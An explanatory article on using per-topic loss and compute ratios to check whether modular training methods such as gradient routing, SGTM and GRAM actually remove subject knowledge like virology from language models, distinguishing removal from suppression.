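# Per-topic loss as a test of whether knowledge has been removed from a language model

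## What is per-topic loss, and what is it used to check?

Per-topic loss measures how well a language model predicts text on one subject, such as virology. Researchers have long used measurements of this kind to compare models across different sorts of writing. Some now use them to check whether a model has lost what it learned about a subject after they deleted part of the model.

The deletion depends on how the model is trained. Ordinarily, a language model spreads what it learns across its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can identify which ones store its knowledge of virology. In these models, developers direct most of what the model learns from virology text into a module, a set of weights reserved for one subject, which they can switch off without changing the rest. They do this mostly for security. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access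 Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note that the knowledge behind vaccine manufacture overlaps with the knowledge behind biological weapons, and they propose that developers switch such modules on only for trusted users with a legitimate need. This works only if switching off a module removes the knowledge, so developers need a way to check that it does.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability. The loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss) is the average of minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

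$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token probability 1 would have a loss of zero.

Suppose a model is given "The protein shell of a virus goes" and the text continues "by the name capsid". Suppose also that each word is one token, and that the model assigns the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.2. The model then changes, and the probability of "capsid" falls to 0.02 while the other three stay the same.

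| Token | Probability before | Loss before (nats) | Probability after | Loss after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| name | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| capsid | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Mean | | 0.98 | | 1.55 |

One word out of four accounts for the whole increase, and it is the only one that calls for any knowledge of viruses.

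Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. It is about 2.7 in the first case above and 4.7 in the second. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary that Roland and colleagues used would have a perplexity of 50,304 and a loss of 10.8 nats on any text.

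Two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so their average losses per token are not comparable. Researchers usually convert the total loss to bits and divide it by the length of the text in bytes, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes. The four words above, with their spaces, occupy 19 bytes, and the first model's loss on them is about 0.30 bits per byte. Differing token counts are hardly a problem when researchers compare a model before and after a deletion, because the tokens are the same both times.

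Developers measure per-topic loss on held-out text, also called validation text, which they keep out of the model's training data. Otherwise a low loss might reflect memorization of those sentences. To keep the two separate, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, searched the training data of their own models for paragraphs that also appeared in the evaluation text, and removed every training document that contained one.

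### Sorting text into topics

*Paloma* measures a model's loss on English text and computer code from 16 sources. Existing labels, such as web addresses, discussion-forum names and file types, divide these sources into 546 domains, with a target of about 100,000 tokens for each. Magnusson and colleagues argued that developers who report one average over a mixed body of text are assuming that the result holds for every kind of text in it. That assumption is often wrong. For example, one of their models, trained only on filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another.

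*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports perplexity on seven slices of *Paloma* before and after further training, to check that the training had not damaged the models' general language ability. A test of whether knowledge has been removed needs the same check on all text outside the removed subject.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), a more recent benchmark in the same line, uses only newly published text, which models are less likely to have seen. It scored 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026 in 14 categories, from biology preprints to Python code. The paper groups the categories into five broad types of text, and the models' scores on any two types were correlated, with coefficients between 0.80 and 0.97. A generally weaker model therefore tends to be weaker on every kind of text. A deletion should instead raise the loss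 on one subject and nowhere else, an unusual pattern that a general loss of quality would not readily produce.

The average loss over all topics would hide this pattern. Virology makes up 0.25% of the tokens in Roland and colleagues' training data. If the validation text had the same proportions, a rise of one nat in the virology loss would raise the average by only 0.0025 nats.

To report loss by topic, researchers must decide which text belongs to which topic, and they have done this in three ways. The simplest is to sort text by source. Roland and colleagues took virology from Europe PMC, a repository of life-science papers, nuclear physics from arXiv and a US Department of Energy repository, and cybersecurity from three arXiv categories. They used Lisp, a rare programming language, to represent specialised code. The risk is that loss on a source can reflect its format as well as its subject.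 Magnusson and colleagues observed that the domains with the most extreme perplexities were full of typesetting commands and other code, which were rare in their models' web training data, and they warned against treating a model's fit to a domain as skill in the field. To reduce this risk, Roland and colleagues added general arXiv papers, processed in the same way, to the ordinary training text, so that the model learns the format of scientific papers whether or not it learns any virology.

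A second way to assign topics is to use a classifier. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used English Wikipedia, where an automatic service scores each article against 64 topics. They gave each article its highest-scoring topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels are rough, since an article on a disease may be labelled medicine but still contain a lot of biology.

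The third way avoids rough labels by generating text with known topics. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate a collection of simple English stories into Spanish, and treated Spanish as the subject to delete. Roland and colleagues used two million synthetic children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. The boundaries between topics are clear in this kind of text, but a language or a story theme is not much like a dangerous field of science.

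### The test

The test uses three sets of topics. The core set is general text, the retain set is text on special subjects that the model should keep, and the forget set is text on subjects that it should lose. When Roland and colleagues wanted a model to keep virology but lose the other specialities, virology was the retain set, and cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp made up the forget set. A different user could move subjects between the retain and forget sets, using the same weights with different modules turned on.

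Most language models today are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). The block multiplies the list of numbers that represents a token by one table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and multiplies them by a second table to produce an update to the token's representation. Roland and colleagues placed a small extra MLP for each special subject beside the main one in every layer and added the outputs together:

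$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the main block, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is either 1 or 0. Ablating a module means switching it off, in this design by setting its $m_i$ to 0. Shilov and colleagues instead reserved a small part of the existing network for biology, including 64 of the 4,096 units in each MLP block, and ablated it by setting its weights to zero. The next section covers how training puts knowledge of a subject in a module or reserved part and keeps it out of the shared weights.

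An ablated model's losses mean little on their own, so the test compares them with those of two other models. The full-data baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the text, including the forget set. The filtered model is trained from scratch without the text that carries the subject's label. Filtered models take a lot of compute because every combination of subjects needs its own training run, and modules are built to avoid those runs. In research, though, a few filtered models serve as the standard for how a model performs when it doesn't know the subject.

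If ablation works, the loss on the forget set should rise to about the filtered model's level, while the losses on the core and retain sets should stay close to the full-data baseline's. If the forget loss hardly moves, the shared weights have probably learned the subject too. If all three losses rise, the ablation has damaged the model in general.

The target on the forget set is the filtered model's loss, which is well below the 10.8 nats of blind guessing. A model that was never trained on a virology paper can still predict most of the words in one, because most of them are ordinary English or scientific prose. Roland and colleagues suspect that in small models, most of the improvement on any special subject comes from general language structure that the core text also teaches, which would leave less for an ablation to remove. How little the filtered model knows about a topic also depends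 on how accurately the training data was labeled, so Shilov and colleagues trained two filtered models, one without the biology articles and one that also lacked medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

### Why researchers measure loss

Most of these experiments use small models, because each comparison requires training several from scratch. Small models do badly on question benchmarks whether or not any knowledge has been removed, so researchers measure loss instead of asking the model questions about viruses. If a model already scores at chance on a four-option test, a loss of knowledge won't show up in its score. Shilov and colleagues say they relied on loss because their largest model, with 254 million parameters (weights), was too small for meaningful results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

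Loss also makes use of every token. The general-knowledge exam MMLU has 14,042 questions over 57 subjects, or about 246 right-or-wrong marks per subject. A *Paloma* domain has around 100,000 tokens, and each yields a graded score, so a fall in probability from 0.2 to 0.02 registers even where the model's first choice of word was wrong both times. (Neighbouring tokens are not independent of each other, so the real advantage is smaller than the raw counts suggest.)

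*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain in reliability. For each benchmark, it divides the spread of scores among comparable models by the random variation in one model's score near the end of training. For models with one billion parameters, replacing the usual scoring with the loss on the correct answers raised this ratio from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of short programming problems. The paper measures loss on answers to benchmark questions rather than on running prose about a topic, but the reasons for the improvement ought to carry over.

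Per-topic loss is also easy to measure. It takes one pass of the model over existing text, and nobody has to write questions or mark answers. The model does not need to follow instructions, which a freshly trained model generally cannot do.

It is less certain how well loss predicts ability. Tan and colleagues found that models with better scores on scientific text and code also did better on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.88. In a preliminary analysis, Magnusson and colleagues found that better fit to some *Paloma* sources was associated with worse results on certain tasks. The 0.88 correlation comes from comparing whole models, many of them very different in size, so it may not hold within one model that has just lost a module. Both teams that built the modules express a similar reservation about their own results.

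### Removal and suppression

Even if loss tracked ability perfectly, it would describe only the model's outputs, while the developer wants to know about the weights. The same increase in loss could come from removal or suppression. Removal means that the weights give no more help with the subject than those of a model never trained on it. Suppression means that the information is still in the weights but does not show in the model's ordinary outputs, so someone with the right technique might recover it.

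Removal in this sense is relative to the filtered model and does not guarantee total ignorance. A filtered model can learn virology from a textbook pasted into its prompt or from enough further training. A successfully ablated model could too, but it should not learn the subject more easily than the filtered model does.

Alongside the modules, Roland and colleagues tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in forget-set text. The loss on that text rose as intended, but a little retraining on the subject restored most of the performance. In a post accompanying the paper, they concluded that MaxEnt suppresses capabilities without truly removing them.

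Per-topic loss alone is not enough to tell whether knowledge has been removed from a model. In the earlier example, the probability of "capsid" may have dropped to 0.02 because the weights that linked viral shells to that word no longer exist. A developer could get the same figure by leaving every weight unchanged and adding an output filter that divides the word's probability by ten. The loss on the phrase is 1.55 nats in both cases, but removing the filter restores the old model.

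## How is a subject confined to a module, and what happens to the losses when it is removed?

Whether a model still links viral shells to the word "capsid" after some of its weights are deleted depends on which weights learned the link, and nobody controls that in ordinary training. In the forward pass of each training step, the model reads a batch of text and predicts its tokens. In the backward pass, backpropagation computes the gradient, which gives the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the loss. An optimizer then shifts all the weights that took part in the prediction slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the text was about.

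Developers confine a subject to a module by changing the forward pass, the backward pass, or both. If they leave a group of weights out of the forward pass, those weights do not affect the prediction and are not updated based on it. Developers can also use every weight in the forward pass and then discard some of the updates.

### Experts without a shared core

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, worked on the forward pass. They replaced each MLP block in a transformer with eight MLPs of the same size, called experts, one for each of eight sources of text such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. The label on a document decides which expert processes it. For a document from domain $d$, the layer computes

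$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_{j} g_j \, \text{FFN}_j(h), \qquad g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{FFN}_j$ is expert $j$. The other seven experts play no part and learn nothing from that document. The rest of the network, including the attention layers (which let each token draw on the tokens before it), serves all eight domains.

Gururangan and colleagues mainly wanted a better and more adaptable model. With the smallest models, their design had an average perplexity of 18.4 over the eight domains, against 20.6 for an ordinary model trained for the same time. At the largest size, both averaged 13.8. But their design also allowed an expert to be deleted, and they suggested doing this to restrict access to an unwanted domain.

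DEMix has two weaknesses as a way of removing knowledge. The shared attention layers learn from every domain, so some of what the model learns about a subject may end up outside that subject's expert. The experts also share no MLP, so each must learn grammar and everyday vocabulary from its own documents. This was not a serious problem in the original experiments, where every domain got an equal share of the training and the smallest source held 700 million words. Early trials suggested that placing shared MLP layers between the expert layers made the model worse. But a dangerous speciality is usually a tiny part of the training data, and an expert trained only on virology papers has little text from which to learn English.

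### Routing the gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone and changed the backward pass. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works back through the network, multiplying and adding derivatives as it goes. Gradient routing multiplies each step by a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the piece of text $z$:

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z)}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z) \, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z)}{\tilde{\partial} u} \, \frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

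The sum runs over every quantity $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$, and the tilde marks the altered derivative. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If an $\alpha$ is 0, no learning signal passes through that connection for that piece of text, though the model's prediction does not change.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the learning signal through only one of the numbers that carry information between the middle layers. After training, they looked for the tokens most closely aligned with that number. "California" came first, and Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento were also near the top, although the researchers had applied the restriction only to "California". Related knowledge seems to collect in the same place as knowledge from the labeled examples, an effect they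 call absorption. This effect matters most when some of the subject's text is unlabeled.

Expand, Route, Ablate is a removal method based on gradient routing. It was tested on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data.

1. Expand: add new, randomly initialized units to the MLP blocks in certain layers.
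2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the stories, but on selected tokens in the forget stories, reduce the learning rate of the original units in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that most of the learning goes into the new units.
3. Ablate: delete the new units, then train very briefly on retain stories to repair the damage.

The deletion raised the loss on forest stories. But the loss on the other stories was also higher than with the alternative methods, and it increased as the researchers routed more text.

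The damage was easier to see in a larger test on a 700-million-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. When they deleted those units, the loss rose by 1.69 nats on the target, a collection of biology papers, and by 1.94 nats on general web text. By the standard of the three-set test, the ablation had damaged the whole model.

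A difference in the intended direction appeared only after 32 steps of repair training on web text and a brief retraining on two biology documents. The biology loss was then 0.18 nats above its original level and the web loss 0.03 nats above. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the biology figure only to 0.17, so little of the increase came from those words. This is fair evidence that the deleted units held more virology than general knowledge. But the model was unfit to deploy straight after the deletion, probably because the 80 units had been active throughout training on every kind of text and the rest of the network had come to rely on their outputs.

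### Reserved weights and the Wikipedia test

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method that Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia, deals with this problem by training the network to work without the reserved weights. In each transformer block, those weights consist of the 64 MLP units mentioned earlier and one of the 32 attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. What happens to a document during training depends on its label:

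- If the label is biology, the whole network takes part in the forward pass, and the backward pass computes all the gradients as usual. The training program then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero before the optimizer acts, so only the reserved weights change.
- If the document belongs to a sample of confidently labeled non-biology text, the program sets the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass. The remaining weights have to predict the text alone, as they will after ablation, and only they learn from it.
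- All other text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the sample in the second group was only 10% of the non-biology text. Training on the other 90% was allowed to update any weight, partly because article-level labels miss some biology.

Under the first rule, Shilov and colleagues block the gradients of the weights after backpropagation has finished. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked the gradients of activations, the intermediate numbers that pass through the network, which cuts off the learning signal to earlier layers and distorts the updates there. Their method also let forget text update the second table of weights in each MLP block. When Shilov and colleagues ran the older method on Wikipedia, its final losses, on biology and on everything else, were about the same as those of a filtered model that had completed only 20% of its training.

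Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens. They set aside 5,000 articles from each subcategory for testing and grouped the results into biology, related subjects (medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment) and general knowledge (culture, geography, and history and society). They compared the model with a baseline trained on the full data and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology, and the strict filter also removed the related subjects. They averaged the losses over three training runs.

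They plotted the retain loss on the horizontal axis and the forget loss on the vertical axis. Each training run is a line with a point for every saved checkpoint, and the line moves down and to the left as both losses fall during training. The chart lets readers compare the biology losses of models that are equally good at everything else. A model that has learned little of anything also has a high biology loss, which readers can mistake for successful removal if they see only the final pair of losses.

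The ablated SGTM model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model when compared at the same loss on general knowledge or at the same loss on the related subjects. This is possible because the filters work on whole articles. Biology inside an article labeled as geography remains in the filtered training data, whereas SGTM seems to store some of it in the reserved weights.

SGTM's final loss on general knowledge was slightly higher than the full-data baseline's, about equivalent to training the baseline with 5% less compute. The filtered models had a lower general-knowledge loss than the baseline because they trained on other text in place of biology. On the related subjects, SGTM's loss was equivalent to a 38% cut in the baseline's compute, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Some of this increase is unavoidable because biology articles help a model predict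 medical ones, and the weak filter's 7% is a rough estimate of how much. The rest is a drawback for anyone who wants a model with knowledge of medicine but not biology.

More important for access control, the SGTM model was already poor at biology before ablation, with a loss that the baseline had reached using 85% less compute. One attention head and 64 units per block were apparently not enough to learn the subject when biology text could not update any other weights. A high forget loss after ablation is therefore not always caused by the ablation, so a test also needs to measure the loss with the module switched on. Shilov and colleagues got a better balance by reserving 256 units and letting biology text update the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the second weight table in each MLP block. The shortfall on biology was then 30% before ablation and 88% after it,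 compared with 95% for a filtered model.

### Leaving the shared weights open

Both earlier methods stop the subject's text from updating the shared weights. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, do not block any gradients. They wanted to delete the contribution of any one of about six million Wikipedia articles, and a separate module for each article would have made the model far too large.

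Each MLP block in the model has 500 shared units, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" units. Each article switches on 100 of the sinks. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks them, so the same title always gives the same 100. Two articles have an average of 1.25 sinks in common, and about 75,000 articles use each sink. To remove an article, the developer prevents the model from switching on that combination of sinks again.

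Both the sinks and the shared units can learn a fact, but it settles in the sinks because, according to Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, the two groups learn at different effective speeds. Suppose that only one article mentions a certain village's flood. Each time the article comes up in training, it updates the shared units toward that fact, but millions of other articles update them in other directions before it comes up again. The article's sinks get the same update with much less interference, because they are off for almost all other text, so they fit the fact first. Once the model predicts the fact well, the loss on it is low and the gradient nearly vanishes, so the shared units learn little more about it and any trace they picked up fades. Facts that appear in many articles are reinforced repeatedly and stay in the shared units. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025)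 had earlier used this effect to isolate memorized passages, but its sinks did not correspond to known sources.

The experiment involved training a model with one billion parameters and testing it on fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of plausible wrong ones. Removing an article was simulated by replacing its sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model mostly lost the facts that had appeared only in the removed article and kept those that several articles shared, much like a model retrained without the article. It kept some facts that had appeared only in the removed article, but the retrained model could predict those too, presumably from related text. The experiment tested the removal of individual facts, not a whole field of knowledge. Virology papers constantly repeat the same knowledge, which by this explanation will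 be stored in the shared units unless the developer treats the whole field as a single source.

### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), lets the developer adjust how much of the subject text trains the shared weights. It uses the design from the previous section, in which each layer adds the outputs of the active modules $E_i$ to that of the main MLP, $E_1$, which is always on. Because the main MLP is large and has learned from general text, a module does not need to learn English by itself, as a DEMix expert does. The core is everything outside the modules: the main MLPs, the attention layers, the embeddings and the output layer.

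Every batch contains text with only one label, and two probabilities decide what happens to it:

| Text in the batch | Active in the forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text, with probability $1 - p_{\text{cr}}$ | Core | Core |
| General text, with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Subject text, with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ | Core and the subject's module | Core and the subject's module |
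| Subject text, with probability $1 - p_{\text{as}}$ | Core and the subject's module | The subject's module only |

The first of these, $p_{\text{cr}}$ ("core robustness"), exposes the core to the modules during training on general text, so that the core's performance doesn't depend on which modules are on. The second, $p_{\text{as}}$ ("auxiliary spread"), is the probability that a batch of subject text also updates the core. When it is 0, subject text never changes the core, which is close to SGTM's rule for biology. When it is 1, every batch of subject text updates the core, and only the module's presence keeps the subject from spreading there, as with the sinks.

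The core and each module have separate optimizers. The usual optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, so a shared one could keep changing a module's weights during batches that should not affect them.

### Adapters on a filtered base

A simpler way to keep virology out of the core is to finish the core first. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a method that trains a base model on general text alone, freezes its weights, and then trains a small add-on for each subject. The add-ons are LoRA adapters (for "low-rank adaptation"). An adapter leaves a table of weights $W$ as it is and adds to it the product of two much thinner tables:

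$$W' = W + BA$$

In the 800-million-parameter version, each large MLP table has 1,600 by 6,400 entries, or about 10.2 million. Tables $A$ and $B$ are each 128 entries wide on their shorter side and together hold about 1.0 million entries. Only $A$ and $B$ change when the adapter learns virology. The researchers mixed general text into this second stage of training so that the model would keep its general ability with the adapter on.

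Removing the adapter leaves exactly the base model, which never saw any text with the subject's label. By construction, then, removal is as good as filtering, and it doesn't depend on where the knowledge settled during training. The drawback is that, to match the compute of one ordinary training run, the base has to stop training early and leave some compute for the adapters. In runs on children's stories, shifting compute from the adapters to the base raised the core compute ratio (the share of its training that the full-data baseline needed to reach the same loss) from 0.82 to 0.90, but lowered the retain ratio from 1.06 to 0.90.

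The kind of module seems to matter little for the losses. Roland and colleagues also built GRAM with LoRA adapters instead of small MLPs, and the two-stage method with small MLPs instead of adapters. In both cases, the losses depended mainly on the training procedure.

### What the losses showed on children's stories

Roland and colleagues ran their widest comparison on Simple Stories, a synthetic collection with 48 labeled topics. They made the first four topics in alphabetical order removable (*A Deadline or Time Limit*, *Alien Encounters*, *Bygone Eras* and *Cultural Traditions*) and treated the other 44 as core text. The models had 26 million parameters. GRAM's main MLP had 1,856 units per layer and each module had 192, so GRAM with one module on matched the baseline's 2,048. For filtering, they trained five separate models, one on the core text alone and four on the core plus one removable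 topic each. They put GRAM into the same five configurations by switching modules on and off, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

The table gives average compute ratios. The full-data baseline scores 1 on every set by definition. High values are good for the core and retain sets, and low values are good for the forget set.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
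| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Separate fully finetuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Variation between seeds could explain the difference in loss between GRAM and filtering. One GRAM model therefore gave about the same losses as five filtered models, with a fifth of the training.

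The forget ratio for filtering is as high as 0.78 because children's stories are alike in most respects, and a model can learn much of what a story about aliens requires from the other topics. Any method therefore has only the range between 0.78 and 1 in which to show removal on this data. The range varies by topic. With only *Alien Encounters* retained, the forget ratio for *A Deadline or Time Limit* was 0.65 with filtering and 0.61 with GRAM.

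The difference shows in the stories the models wrote. Roland and colleagues gave each model an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The full-data baseline continued with a spaceship landing in his backyard and a small green alien. GRAM also wrote about an alien when its aliens module was on. With the module off, it wrote equally fluent prose about tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model, trained without alien stories, wrote about a dancing broomstick and a robot.

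DEMix has by far the lowest, and therefore the best, forget ratio in the table, but its core ratio is just as low. Its loss on the forgotten topics is high because the model is bad at everything. With a topic's own expert switched on, DEMix had a retain ratio of 0.18 on that topic, worse than the 0.26 it scored on topics whose experts were off. Each expert had seen so few stories that it predicted its own topic worse than the core-text expert did. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core, and they left DEMix out of their larger experiment.

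The same caution applies, less strongly, to the LoRA adapters. Their forget ratio is lower than filtering's, but so is their core ratio, so some of their apparent advantage probably comes from a base model with less training. That base model has seen the same text as a core-only filtered model, but less of it, so there is no other obvious reason for it to do worse on text about aliens.

GRAM's results held up with more modules. Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. The core ratio stayed around 0.88 and the retain ratio around 0.9. The forget ratio ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and rose somewhat with the number of topics. The researchers attributed this rise to each module having less text to learn from.

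### How much of the subject should the core learn?

The researchers then varied $p_{\text{as}}$ on the same stories, with $p_{\text{cr}}$ fixed at 0.5:

| $p_{\text{as}}$ | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

All three ratios rise together. When subject text may update the core, the core has more text to learn from, so it gets better at stories in general, including those on topics it is not supposed to learn. No setting gives the best value in every column, so a developer has to decide how much general quality to give up for cleaner removal. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5.

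Even at $p_{\text{as}} = 1$, where every batch of alien stories updates the core, the forget ratio was below 1, at 0.89. The module was on for all those batches and learned part of the material, much as the sinks do in Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's model. At 0.3, the setting behind the main results, nearly a third of the subject batches updated the core, yet GRAM's forget ratio was no higher than filtering's. The core may still have learned something from those batches, because it was very slightly weaker than the filtered models, and that difference could mask a small amount of leaked knowledge.

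Varying $p_{\text{cr}}$ shows why the core must be trained on general text both with and without the modules. At 0, no module was on while the core trained on general text. The core ratio was then 0.98 with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because the module had never been trained on general text and its output interfered. At 1, a module was on in every batch of general text, and the core ratio fell to 0.79 when the researchers switched all the modules off. The core had come to depend on them, which is probably what went wrong in Cloud and colleagues' virology test. For values from 0.4 to 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 whether all modules were off or one was on.

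### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Children's stories are an easy test because their topics are shallow and their labels are always right. For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of core text, including 13.4 billion from educational web pages, 2.4 billion of computer code and 160 million from general scientific papers. Each of the four special subjects had about 40 million tokens. Each module had 49 million parameters, with 640 units per layer compared with 6,400 in the main MLP. The researchers set $p_{\text{as}}$ to 0.5 and $p_{\text{cr}}$ to 0.2.

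They again compared five configurations, with three seeds each. GRAM and the LoRA adapters both came close to the filtered models on all three sets of text. The core ratio for filtering was 0.99, so the filtered models, GRAM and the adapters all lost little general ability. The adapters no longer trailed on the core as they had with the stories, perhaps because the special subjects were now only 1% of the data and training on them took little from the base. These losses alone give no reason to prefer GRAM to the simpler adapters. Roland and colleagues point out that small amounts of subject text and a single pass through the data favor LoRA, which may lack the capacity for longer training on a subject.

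The retain results also depended on how batches were combined during training. Training a large model involves summing the gradients from many small batches before each update. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM runs, all the small batches in one update had to follow the same row of the table of rules, so an update might consist entirely of virology text. This slowed the learning of the special subjects, and the researchers compensated by drawing subject text three or four times as often as its share of the data. They later wrote a version that mixes different kinds of batches in one update and keeps their gradients separate. In a single run at 200 million parameters, mixing raised GRAM's retain ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the forget ratio, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. Mixing also mattered for the ordinary baseline, which scored only 0.76 on the special subjects without it.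 A retain ratio well below 1 can therefore result from how the batches were combined, and doesn't necessarily mean that the module is too small for its subject.

### Several modules at once, and partly open modules

Four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects. Whether one GRAM model can replace 16 filtered ones depends on whether the modules interfere with each other, since training never turns on more than one at a time. Roland and colleagues compared the virology loss with only the virology module on and with all four on, and GRAM did about equally well in both cases. The LoRA adapters did not combine as well. With all four active, the compute ratios fell on virology and on every other kind of text. A possible reason is that GRAM's modules and core are trained together, while each adapter is trained separately on a frozen base, so nothing keeps its changes compatible with those of the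 other adapters. The researchers say they have no clear explanation for the difference.

They also tried settings between off and on. In place of the switch $m_i$, which is either 0 or 1, they multiplied the module's output by a number $t$ anywhere between the two:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + t \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

As $t$ increased from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on the module's own subject rose steadily from its ablated level to about 1. For virology, it reached 0.98 with GRAM and 0.95 with a LoRA adapter. The core ratio stayed close to 1 throughout for all four subjects. A developer could set $t$ between 0 and 1 to give a user partial access to a subject. The core ratio is also a check on the ablation results, because it would have changed too if switching the module off had disturbed the model more generally.

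## How large is a given increase in loss, and compared with which model?

An increase of 0.1 nats in a model's virology loss might cancel a small part of its training or most of it. Loss falls fast at the start of training and then more and more slowly, so reducing it by a tenth of a nat takes much more compute late in training than early on. Shilov and colleagues point out that a model near random guessing needs far less data and compute to get from a loss of 10 to 9 than a good model needs to get from 3 to 2. If loss falls in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$, where $s$ is the number of training steps, getting from 10 to 9 takes 2.9 times as many steps, and getting from 3 to 2 takes 58 times as many. The rate of decline also differs between subjects and between model sizes. Researchers therefore convert losses into amounts of training before comparing them.

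### Compute ratio

The compute ratio that Roland and colleagues use for GRAM is the fraction of its training that the full-data baseline needed to reach a given loss. They calculate it separately for each subject:

1. During the baseline's training, they measure its loss on held-out text about the subject roughly 100 times, at equal intervals.
2. They fit a curve to these measurements, pooling all the baseline runs of the same size:

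$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

3. They invert the curve, which gives the number of baseline steps that corresponds to any loss $\ell$:

$$s(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

4. They divide the tested model's number of steps by the baseline's:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

$A$ sets the height of the curve and $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. The offset $s_0$ keeps the loss finite at step zero. Only the baseline needs repeated measurements, since the loss of every other model is measured once, at the end of its training.

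In the last step, Roland and colleagues put the baseline's final loss through the fitted curve instead of using the actual length of its training. If the curve is slightly off, the error should then affect the top and bottom of the fraction in much the same way and mostly cancel. When $s_0$ is 0, $A$ drops out completely:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \left(\frac{\ell_{\text{baseline}}}{\ell_{\text{model}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

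Suppose the baseline finishes with a loss of 2.00 on virology and an ablated model has a loss of 2.10. If $\alpha$ is 0.10, the ratio is $(2.00/2.10)^{10}$, or 0.61. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, it is $(2.00/2.10)^{20}$, or 0.38. The same increase of 0.10 nats returns the model to 61% of the baseline's training in the first case and 38% in the second, because each step of training lowers the loss less on a flatter curve. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of 2.14 on the steeper curve and 2.07 on the flatter one.

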